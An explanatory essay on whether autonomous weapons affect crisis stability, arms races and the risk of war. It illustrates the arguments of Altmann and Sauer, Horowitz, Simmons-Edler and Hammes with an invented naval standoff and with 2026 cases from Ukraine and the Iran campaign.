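# Autonomous weapons, crisis stability and arms races under different distributions of power

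## What autonomous weapons, crisis stability and the distribution of power mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Navies have owned simple versions for decades, and since about 2024 forces in the war in Ukraine have used versions that recognise targets with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the public argument is about whether a machine may take a human life. Scholars of strategy also ask whether these weapons make rival states more likely to race for arms, strike first in a crisis or go to war by accident. They ask, too, whether the answer depends on how many great powers there are and how evenly matched they are. Most of the vocabulary for these questions comes from the Cold War study of nuclear weapons.

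### Two patrols in a strait

Suppose two states, Arland and Borea, both claim a strait, and each keeps twenty armed uncrewed boats there. (An uncrewed weapon has no one aboard, but it may be either remotely controlled or autonomous.) Borea has just seized an Arland trawler, and the two patrols pass within a few hundred metres of each other. Both navies have set their boats to return fire without human approval, because an officer on shore would need several seconds to understand an attack, and by then the boats would be destroyed. Low sun flashes off a Borean hull, Arland's software classifies the flash as a missile launch, and Arland's boats shoot. Borea's boats shoot back. A minute later, a dozen boats are wrecked, although both governments had meant to negotiate.

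The states in this example are imaginary, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes the mechanism. It considers swarms, which are large groups of uncrewed weapons that coordinate with one another. When two hostile swarms are close together, each side's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, and a glint of sun, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could trigger a response. Neither side can rehearse the encounter, because it would need the enemy's software to do so. The result is usually called inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that follows from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. Here the deliberate act was the order that let the boats return fire. If a third state had faked the launch signal to make the two navies fight, the term would be catalytic escalation.

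Suppose now that there is no flash and Arland's admiral decides whether to shoot. In this invented example, Arland loses 4 of its 20 boats if it shoots first and 16 if Borea does, and neither side loses any if nobody shoots. The difference between 16 and 4, 12 boats, is Arland's first-strike advantage. Let *p* be the admiral's estimate of the chance that Borea is about to shoot. Waiting loses 16 × *p* boats on average and shooting loses 4, so shooting looks better once *p* passes one quarter. If Arland spreads its boats out and adds decoys so that an attack by Borea would sink only 6, the first-strike advantage drops to 2 boats, and shooting looks better only once the admiral thinks an attack is about 67% likely.

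Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first, and the dispersed patrol comes much closer to it. The calculation is crude because it leaves out all the losses of a war except boats, and no real admiral knows *p*. But Borea's admiral is doing the same calculation, and each admiral knows the other is doing it, so a large first-strike advantage also raises *p* itself.

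### Degrees of autonomy

People have long disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that autonomy is a matter of degree, though people keep looking for a yes-or-no answer. Weapons vary in how much discretion they have in selecting and engaging targets, and this depends on human choices about their use as well as on the technology. Horowitz and Kahn trace the idea of autonomous weapons to 1916 and the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr., whose light-chasing "electric dog" came with the promise of self-guiding torpedoes.

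The land mine is near the bottom of the scale. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) that a mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship defence gun that dates from the 1980s, does rather more. It detects incoming missiles and fires on them faster than a sailor could. Altmann and Sauer would call such a gun automatic because it stays on its ship, shoots at objects and repeats pre-programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon in their sense works for longer periods in open and changing surroundings, and may attack people. They admit that the grey area between the two is large. It already includes defensive systems that aim at the source of incoming fire.

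Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) treats it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's test. A more limited feature, called last-mile autonomy, has become common in Ukraine. As Horowitz explains in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a pilot steers the drone most of the way, and if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, the drone continues to the target by itself.

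Swarms are hard to place on this scale because coordination and target selection are separate abilities. In October 2016, the US Defense Department flew a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that adjusted their formation and made collective decisions about flight. A swarm could do this and still need a person to approve each attack.

The Pentagon divides the scale into three levels, which match fairly well the academic idea of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, and the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack on its own but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack. The boundaries between these levels are blurry. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a formation of tanks. Just Security raises the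 case of a swarm that arrives twenty minutes later, when the formation has scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, it is hard to say that the operator chose those targets.

Policy can also keep a weapon less autonomous than its engineering would allow. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. In Ukraine, the firm DevDroid builds machine guns that detect and track people automatically. Its head told the BBC, in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that the company could enable automatic firing but leaves it out for fear of hitting its own side. In the strait, the difference between a boat that waits for orders and one that does not may be a software setting, which Arland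 cannot see on Borea's boats.

States negotiating at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a description of autonomous weapons only on 4 September 2026. Their text covers combinations of weapons and other components that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator intervening, with loss of life as the result. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) shows how broadly "capable" could be read. In a network where any sensor may feed any launcher, a radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. For questions of stability, it makes more sense to go by what the weapon does once someone has activated it, and to include attacks that destroy only machines, since the fight in the strait might start a war without killing anyone.

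### The weapon, the adviser and the decision to fight

Horowitz and Kahn also separate three stages of a military operation that public debate tends to treat as one. Leaders first decide to fight. Commanders and their staffs then work out what to attack, and some militaries now use AI decision-support software for this. The software recommends targets to people and is not itself a weapon. Finally, someone uses a weapon, which may be autonomous to some degree or not at all.

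The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. It shows commanders a shared live picture of the battlefield and lets them check how other programs have labelled what is there. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from the supplier's claim that the number doubles every six months. A July 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an exercise in which a 20-person team with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that the software turns hours or days of work into seconds.

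Not everyone finds the separation reassuring. In an AFP article carried by Gulf News, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and de Roucy-Rochegonde asked what keeps an operator from approving the machine's list without checking it. That worry is fair, but it concerns the quality of human judgement and is no reason to call the software a weapon. A more serious problem for the scheme is that militaries may link sensors, software and launchers so tightly that the second and third stages merge. For now the distinction is useful for analysing crises, because a leader who trusts a hasty assessment and orders an attack has made a different kind of mistake from the one in the strait, where nobody ordered the first shot.

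### What is in use in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system aboard had guided the drone and picked its final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the report's evidence. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the drones. The one from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so they could examine its stored terrain images and code, which they said showed the kinds of object it had learned to attack. They said an operator programs a course to a place such as a petrol station, and the software picks a specific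 target there, such as a propane tank, as the drone approaches.

The investigators and officials were Ukrainian, and the wreckage they showed the Times's reporters came from two other drones. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. The claim that the software chose the point of impact, rather than flying to a stored coordinate, depends on the experts' reading of the code. If they are right, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon even though a person chose the petrol station. Negotiators in Geneva had taken the same view in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft under which a weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator sets the parameters of the target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these are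 the first such deaths that Ukraine has documented. The minicomputers cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can find them on resale markets, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants, and thinks this was probably the first time autonomous weapons killed soldiers. There may have been an earlier case, since a 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Russia has also fielded the V2U, a drone that, according to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven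 Autonomy*, selects targets independently and uses visual markings to stay with others of its type.

It is less clear whether the United States has used such weapons. Just Security wrote in July that it knew of no report that the country had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, but AFP wrote in November that analysts had noted such weapons in the US attacks on Iran. AFP also wrote that they were not yet widely used anywhere. Most of the autonomy that militaries use at scale is still last-mile guidance towards a target that a person has picked.

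### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The standard definitions of stability come from work on nuclear deterrence. Altmann and Sauer took theirs from *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*, a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress.

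The Office defined crisis stability as how far the make-up of the two sides' forces reduces the incentive to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. A weapon is destabilising if it adds to that incentive, especially if it gives a leader reason "to attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". The incentive grows as a leader loses hope of avoiding war and has more to gain from going first. Missile submarines at sea are stabilising because an enemy cannot destroy many of them in a first strike. Large numbers of accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each are destabilising because they threaten the other side's means of retaliation. The Office thought the American and Soviet forces of 1985 were fairly stabilising on balance, since either country could devastate the other even after a full-scale first strike.

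Altmann and Sauer also apply the idea to non-nuclear forces and to the step from a small war to a larger one. This extension is reasonable, but it changes what a state can gain by striking first. A state that destroys its rival's nuclear forces may escape retaliation altogether. If Arland sinks Borea's whole patrol, Borea still has the rest of its navy and a reason to retaliate.

Arms-race stability concerns how states build weapons over time. By the Office's account, a deployment is destabilising when it is likely to prompt a matching deployment from the other side, and then a still larger one from the first. Arsenal size is not the test, since two states can hold huge forces for decades without setting off a continuing cycle of build-ups.

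"Stable" does not simply mean "good" here. The Office conceded that a state might welcome a race it was sure of winning at an acceptable cost, and that a race in purely defensive systems might wind down on its own once both sides felt safe. It also recorded a dissent from the strategist Colin Gray, who held that real stability required the West to be able to defeat the Soviet Union and survive. The Office observed that this requirement rules out mutual deterrence.

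### The security dilemma

Rivals can fall into an arms build-up even when neither wants to attack, because what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure, and they respond in kind. This is called the security dilemma. Suppose Arland adds ten boats because it fears for its fishermen. Borea sees the fleet grow from twenty boats to thirty but cannot see the motive, so it orders ten of its own. How severe the dilemma is depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Where attack is easy, Arland's ten extra boats will alarm Borea whatever Arland intends.

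The two kinds of instability reinforce each other. An arms race can produce weapons that make crises more dangerous, and Altmann and Sauer give the multiple-warhead missile as the Cold War example. A state that fears a first strike also buys weapons to guard against it, which is how they explain the development of nuclear submarines. But the Office of Technology Assessment counted those submarines as stabilising, so the two kinds of instability need not keep worsening each other. Much depends on what a frightened state buys. Borea has little to fear if Arland spends its money on decoys and dispersal, but if Arland buys more boats that can sink Borea's patrol in one volley, Borea's admiral has a new reason to shoot first.

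### Number, equality and speed of change

Polarity is the number of great powers in the international system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Scholars sometimes disagree about the count because they have no agreed threshold at which a state becomes a great power. They also disagree about whether having more great powers makes war more likely.

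The number of great powers doesn't show how equal they are or how fast their relative strength is changing. Suppose two great powers split their combined strength 50–50 in one world and 70–30 in another. Both worlds are bipolar, but the weaker state in the second has far more to fear. If the 70–30 split lasts for fifty years, both states have time to get used to it. If it narrows to 52–48 within ten, the leader may wonder whether it would be better to fight now than later. A period in which a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading one is called a power transition, and it can happen without any change in polarity. So if war breaks out in a bipolar world as the challenger draws level, the number of powers may have had little to do with it.

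Polarity also differs from the number of states that own a weapon. Altmann and Sauer count two countries with armed drones in 2001 and ten in 2016, and they expect autonomy to spread more easily than earlier military technologies because it consists largely of software, which others can copy or steal. A world with two great powers could thus contain dozens of states able to send autonomous patrols to sea. Arland and Borea might be those two great powers, or they might be small neighbours, each with a treaty that obliges a great power to defend it.

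## The case that autonomous weapons make war more likely

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer made the fullest version of this case in a 2017 article. They expect autonomous weapons to spread, set off an arms race and make crises harder to control. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which has called for limits on such weapons since 2010, and their article ends by recommending a ban. Riley Simmons-Edler of Harvard Medical School and several colleagues have since added the argument that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. The two arguments overlap only in part, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

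### Spread and racing

Altmann and Sauer begin by arguing that autonomous weapons are easy to make. A nuclear weapon takes ores, centrifuges and a large state programme, all of which other governments can watch for or try to block. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, rely heavily on parts and software that civilian firms develop anyway. For example, the price of lidar, the laser sensor that self-driving cars use to sense their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. A professional military would still want weapons that are reliable and can tell soldiers from civilians, but a less scrupulous government could settle for a remotely controlled drone that fires whenever a simple program recognises a pattern. Engineers could already build such a drone in 2017.

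The computing needs are modest too. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that the American firm Shield AI specifies a chip performing 100 trillion operations a second for its V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. US export controls applied only to chips that performed at least 4,800 trillion. The V-Bat's chip is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the same family of minicomputers that investigators found in the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia.

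A technology can spread without an arms race. Altmann and Sauer think rivals race when a new technology seems to promise a clear advantage and neither side can tell how far the other has got. Each then hurries to avoid falling behind, and sees the other doing the same. In *Speed Kills* (2016), they asked who would allow a "killer robot gap". The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that American politicians feared but that turned out not to exist.

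Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, think autonomous weapons raise the risk of war even before anyone deploys them. Nobody knows how much the weapons will matter in battle, so governments may overestimate them to be on the safe side. Peacetime tests do little to resolve this uncertainty, so governments may even look for a conflict in which to try them out. It is plausible that governments would overestimate the weapons, but the claim that they would seek a conflict to test them is speculative, and the paper names no government that went to war for this reason.

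### Speed and untested encounters

A remotely controlled weapon has to wait while data travels to an operator and a command travels back, which can take up to a few seconds, and the operator may want minutes to think. Altmann and Sauer expect militaries to accept these delays only where they would not lose the fight as a result. There will be fewer such cases if the other side's weapons fire on their own, so one side's use of autonomous weapons adds to the pressure on the other to remove people from the decision to fire. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in things that happen faster than people can react, such as electronic warfare. But Work conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how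 to compete.

Once both sides have given in to that pressure, they face the same problem as the two patrols in the strait, whose software nobody could test together beforehand. Altmann and Sauer compare such encounters with stock-market crashes in which trading programs reacted to one another, and with nuclear alarms that people recognised as false in time.

The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues gives a reason to distrust the software even when it isn't interacting with an opponent's. Modern AI is often brittle, meaning that its performance can fall sharply when conditions differ from its training, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Further tuning for one setting can make it worse in others. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics, and its makers might not find out until a war. The paper also describes a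 hypothetical autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and shoots back. A human guard would probably understand that the other side fired those shots to avoid a fight.

### Attacks that look cheap

Apart from the risk of accidents, Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons will tempt governments into deliberate attacks, including surprise attacks. The attacker risks no crews, which lowers the political risk, especially in a democracy. The weapons may be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm is hard to stop because it can come from many directions at once. They concede that none of these features would change much in isolation, since a weapon does not become more likely to be used merely because it is cheap, but they think the combination will make attacking more tempting.

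Suppose Arland's cabinet is considering a raid on Borea's naval base (the numbers are invented). With crewed aircraft, it expects to lose 20 pilots and gives the raid a 40% chance of success. Using large drones instead would spare the pilots, but the raid would still be a bad idea because it would probably fail and start a war. The cabinet might take the plan seriously if it could use a drone swarm that costs less than two crewed aircraft and has an 85% chance of success. If Borea also has a swarm, its cabinet knows it could lose the base by waiting, so it too has a reason to attack first.

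Very small drones can carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but Altmann and Sauer argue that this is enough to kill a political leader or wreck a sensitive piece of equipment, and that larger aircraft could release the drones near the target.

Altmann and Sauer apply the same reasoning to nuclear forces. Swarms might attack missile launchers and command systems, or exposed parts such as antennas and air intakes. Even unarmed underwater drones might threaten the submarines that give a state its second-strike capability, because other forces could sink the submarines they tracked. Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming a nuclear rival this way, but they think the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous and distrustful. Their argument requires only that swarms look threatening, which makes it easier to defend but harder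 to test.

### Wars with fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons make war more likely by reducing domestic opposition to it. A government that starts a war normally loses soldiers, and therefore public support. If machines do the fighting, fewer of its soldiers die and it meets less opposition. This makes it easier to win public support for invading a much weaker country. It also makes small clashes with an equal easier to start, and any of these could grow into a larger war.

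This effect doesn't require superhuman AI. Better engineering might reduce accidents, but it wouldn't help here, because the effect grows stronger as the weapons get better at replacing soldiers. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human forces would. It treats this assumption as optimistic, but uses it to show that its conclusion doesn't depend on the weapons being indiscriminate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arland fights one war a decade and that 10,000 people die in it. If machines reduce the toll to 6,000 per war but Arland now fights two wars a decade, deaths per decade rise to 12,000.

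If the weaker side cannot hurt the attacker by killing its soldiers, it may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians, and the attacker's public would then suffer after all. Having fewer people on the battlefield also means fewer witnesses, so voters and even civilian leaders may know little about what the machines are doing.

This argument should apply best to democracies, because a ruler who already ignores casualties has less restraint to lose. Its weak point is the evidence. The paper cites research suggesting that military dominance can bring more low-level conflict and terrorism, but it does not measure whether governments with uncrewed forces start more wars. It also said in 2024 that autonomous weapons were not yet central to any country's defence but might become so within five to ten years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*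 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) builds on the paper and calls its evidence compelling, but does not test the political claim.

Many governments share these worries. In the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a summary of states' submissions, several states said that the weapons could lower the threshold for using force. Several also said that escalation could come from machine-to-machine interaction, faster warfare and fewer casualties for the user. The summary shows that these views are common, but it offers little help in judging whether they are true.

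### How the premises fit together

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely in four ways, which depend on different conditions. The table shows how each would change if states kept a person in the loop for every attack, or if only one side had the weapons.

| Route to war | What it needs | With a person approving each attack | With only one side armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental clash between machines | Spread to both sides, pressure for speed, untested interaction | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
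| Deliberate first attack | Few casualties, low cost and swarms that are hard to stop | Weakens, because large swarms become harder to use | Remains for the armed side |
| Fear for nuclear forces | Uncrewed weapons that seem able to find or damage them | Remains | Remains for the unarmed side |
| Politically cheap war | Governments that fear losing soldiers | Remains | Remains |

Only the argument about accidental clashes depends on all of its premises being true. If each of its three premises has a 70% chance of being true (an invented figure) and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. But autonomous weapons could also make war more likely by making it politically easier to start. If that danger has an independent 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one of the two dangers is real is about 67%. A critic who shows that militaries will keep people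 in charge has therefore answered only part of the case.

The arguments about deliberate first attacks and domestic politics are less separate, because both assume that governments use force more readily when their own people are safe. If that is false, the argument from domestic politics fails completely, and the argument about first attacks loses one of its three parts. Altmann and Sauer say the latter argument needs all three parts in combination.

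Altmann and Sauer also concede that their escalatory mechanisms would not take effect against an adversary without autonomous weapons. This is clearly right for a clash between two sets of software. But the concession follows their discussion of deliberate attacks too, where it is less convincing, since a swarm is presumably more tempting to use against a country that has none. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cover this case in their 2024 paper, and the states' submissions to the UN list asymmetric warfare among the escalation risks. The border patrol that misreads warning shots is another exception, because ordinary soldiers could fire them.

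The 2024 argument applies to uncrewed weapons in general. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the effects they describe will occur whether the weapons are under strict human control or highly autonomous, so long as they are critical to warfare and replace people on the battlefield. Autonomy still matters in practice, because a military that needs a pilot for every drone can replace fewer soldiers. But the researchers think keeping a person in the loop would not solve the problem, so they also want human forces to stay on the battlefield alongside the machines. They concede that if an aggressive power built autonomous forces that nothing else could counter, other states might have to build their own as a deterrent, in which case the weapons might prevent a war.

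### What the view predicts

If the pessimists are right, we should expect that when one leading state deploys autonomous weapons, others will quickly copy it, including poorer states and armed groups. We should also expect militaries to loosen requirements for human approval over time and to justify this by pointing to their rivals. Opposing autonomous patrols that operate close together would sometimes start fights that neither government ordered. States with large uncrewed forces would use force more often than similar states without them, and nuclear powers would begin to treat swarms as a threat to their deterrent.

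The war in Ukraine supports the first two predictions better than the others. Cheap autonomy has spread there, and jamming has given both armies a reason to let drones finish an attack alone. But Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 relied on large numbers of soldiers, and autonomous weapons became common only later. Their use in a war already under way is weak evidence of whether they make governments start wars.

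Several kinds of evidence would weaken the case that autonomous weapons make war more likely. One would be military AI spending that grows no faster than spending in ordinary military modernisation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that this spending is far below the abnormal growth of a real arms race. The same paper notes that arms races do not reliably lead to war, so even a confirmed race would not by itself prove the case. Years of close encounters between autonomous patrols without a fight that nobody ordered would weaken the accident argument, provided that the patrols really had permission to shoot. Cheap and effective defences against swarms would reduce the reward for attacking first, and Altmann and Sauer acknowledged in 2017 that the contest between drones and countermeasures was still open.

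The claim that autonomous weapons make war easier politically is the hardest to check, because wars are rare and the states that buy the most drones may be those that already expected to fight. A useful study would compare similar disputes in which governments could and could not send machines instead of people. The argument would be seriously weakened if governments with that choice used force no more often than those without it, or if their clashes over lost machines regularly ended without retaliation.

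## The case that the danger is conditional or overstated

Michael Horowitz accepts much of the pessimists' account of how autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. But he doubts most militaries will give up control as readily as the pessimists expect, and he thinks the danger changes as soldiers learn what the weapons can do. T. X. Hammes, a former US Marine at the National Defense University, goes further and expects cheap autonomous weapons to help small states deter large ones. The political scientists Caitlin Talmadge and Matthew Kroenig doubt that any weapon matters as much as the aims of the government that owns it.

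### Speed and control

Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), focuses on the possibility that autonomous weapons will make battles faster and leave people with less control over them. An autonomous weapon that does neither should make little difference to stability. If Arland built autonomous boats that attacked only sea mines in its own harbour, Borea would have no new reason to shoot first. The patrol boats in the strait are dangerous because they fire within a fraction of a second, before any officer could stop them. Horowitz also stresses uncertainty about what the technology will be able to do and how the weapons' programs work, so Borea may have to guess which kind of boat it is facing.

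The speed of autonomous weapons can make a crisis more dangerous before anyone fires. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that non-nuclear uses of autonomy pose a potentially large risk to crisis stability, because a country that fights at machine speed can win faster but also lose faster. A government that expects to lose its fleet within minutes of an attack has a reason to attack first.

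Militaries might hold back because they want weapons that work. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that an unreliable or unsafe weapon is by definition a bad one, and that commanders and operators have a strong incentive to get this right because their lives depend on it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies the same argument to nuclear forces and adds that leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation. He says the difficulty of fully testing AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Adoption has been difficult. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that stand in the way of the rapid change the Pentagon wants. But such bottlenecks may have nothing to do with caution, and they may disappear once someone pays to remove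 them.

The reliability argument is a good answer to the fear of a swarm that runs out of control, but a weaker one to the fight in the strait, where Arland's boats misread one flash of sunlight and otherwise did what their commander wanted. Reliability can also be a reason for more autonomy. Horowitz himself calls last-mile autonomy a necessity where jamming is heavy, since a drone that needs a radio link is unreliable there. Caution also varies by regime. Horowitz notes that autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers and might prefer machines that a few loyalists can run from a central command post.

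### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz's 2026 article on AI in nuclear forces describes a cycle in how people trust a new technology. The cycle could apply equally well to AI on a patrol boat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arland's sailors misidentify 10 of every 100 ships they see.

The navy buys software that misidentifies 20 in 100, but its officers believe it misidentifies only 1 and let it decide, so mistakes double. Horowitz calls this stage the automation bias period, when people expect more of a machine than it can deliver and stop looking for its errors. His examples include the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, in which operators of the American Patriot air defence system trusted its identification of friend and foe too much. He thinks this is the most dangerous stage for stability, partly because leaders who overrate their technology may take more risks in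 a crisis. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), a study of the war in Ukraine, argues that emerging technologies misled Russia in roughly this way.

After a fatal mistake, Arland's officers switch the software off. Engineers later reduce its errors to 2 in 100, but the officers believe the figure is 30, so sailors go back to identifying ships themselves and get 10 in 100 wrong. This is the trust gap, which Horowitz compares to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns over breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. The risk at this stage is that militaries don't use systems that would make them safer, such as a warning system that would have exposed a false alarm. In the example, distrust leaves Arland no worse off than before it bought the software, whereas overconfidence doubled its mistakes.

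With more experience, the officers learn that the software gets about 2 in 100 wrong and under what conditions it makes mistakes. They use it where it does better than the sailors, and mistakes fall to about 2 in 100. Horowitz calls this stage calibration and expects it to bring the least harm from misplaced trust or doubt.

Horowitz presents the cycle as a simplified model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without hype, and an early accident can turn a military against a technology for years. A little excess distrust may even be useful in missile warning, because it guards against automation bias. If AI improves slowly, militaries will probably wait, and if it improves very quickly, engineers may fix the flaws before they cause accidents. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest at intermediate speeds, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still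 has serious faults.

Officers may find it unusually hard to learn how autonomous weapons will behave. Arland can learn how its boats behave around fishing vessels, but it cannot practise against Borea's software. If each navy keeps changing its programs to beat the other's, officers on both sides may have to start learning again every few months. Horowitz's remedies include better training and an agreement between rivals to share information about incidents involving autonomous systems.

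### Whether competition defeats caution

Pessimists mainly reply that competition will override a commander's caution. Scharre (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, quotes Robert Work's worry that rivals' machines might make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A commander who distrusts the software may still turn it on if the alternative is losing. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. That would weaken the process that Horowitz relies on to keep bad weapons out of service.

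The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that better testing would not remove the problem, because it cannot cover clashes between two sides' software. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that even weapons that are safe and work properly could speed up combat until people can no longer control it. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

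In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its models, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that the military saw requiring human approval as an unacceptable delay. Horowitz disagreed, telling ChinaTalk that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build autonomous weapons around large language models, and that the dispute was about a possible future request. The episode is weak evidence for either side because it concerned contract terms, not how any commander had set a weapon.

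On the whole, the pessimists are more convincing where speed decides who wins, because even a careful commander who expects slow boats to lose would choose fast ones. Horowitz's argument is stronger where a few minutes' delay matters little, or where a malfunction would be disastrous for the side that owns the weapon.

### Cheap weapons as a defence

Hammes thinks autonomous weapons could make war less likely by making conquest harder. In *The Melians' Revenge* (2019), he argues that small, smart and cheap weapons can give small states combat power that only major powers used to have. In *Defending Europe* (2019), he applies the idea to NATO members near Russia. He argues that they cannot stop an invasion with their current equipment and methods, and doubts that they can count on American help. He thinks that if they trained their reservists differently and gave them large numbers of cheap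 weapons, they could mount a "porcupine defense" that an invader would find too painful to attack.

The weapons could be very cheap. Hammes describes a drone that an aeronautics professor designed and 3D-printed in 2014, with a small electric motor, two batteries and a mobile phone. It could fly 50 km on its own and took about 28 hours to make. Hammes says printers have since become more than 100 times faster, and calculates that a plant with 100 of them could make 10,000 such drones a day. That figure covers only the airframes. An army would also need explosives, reliable target recognition and people who know how to use the drones.

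A state with many weapons can spread them out. Suppose Borea keeps 10 fighter aircraft at one airfield, and Arland can destroy 9 of them with 30 missiles (the numbers are invented). If Borea instead buys 2,000 attack drones and hides them in 200 sheds, the same 30 missiles can destroy at most 30 sheds and 300 drones. Arland gains much less by striking first, and Borea has less reason to launch everything at the first sign of trouble. Hammes (2021) recommends long-range autonomous weapons that blend into a small state's society, and expects new technology to bring a period in which defence dominates the battlefield.

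*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay published by The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), gives this view some qualified support.

The essay finds that autonomous weapons sitting on alert in their bases give an enemy no more reason to strike first than similar weapons under human control would. That changes if the weapons are much harder to find and defeat once active. The enemy then wants to hit them early, their owner wants to activate them before that happens, and each side's preparations push the other to act sooner. The essay also warns against relying on a few exposed centres to program the weapons, a weakness it considers avoidable in principle.

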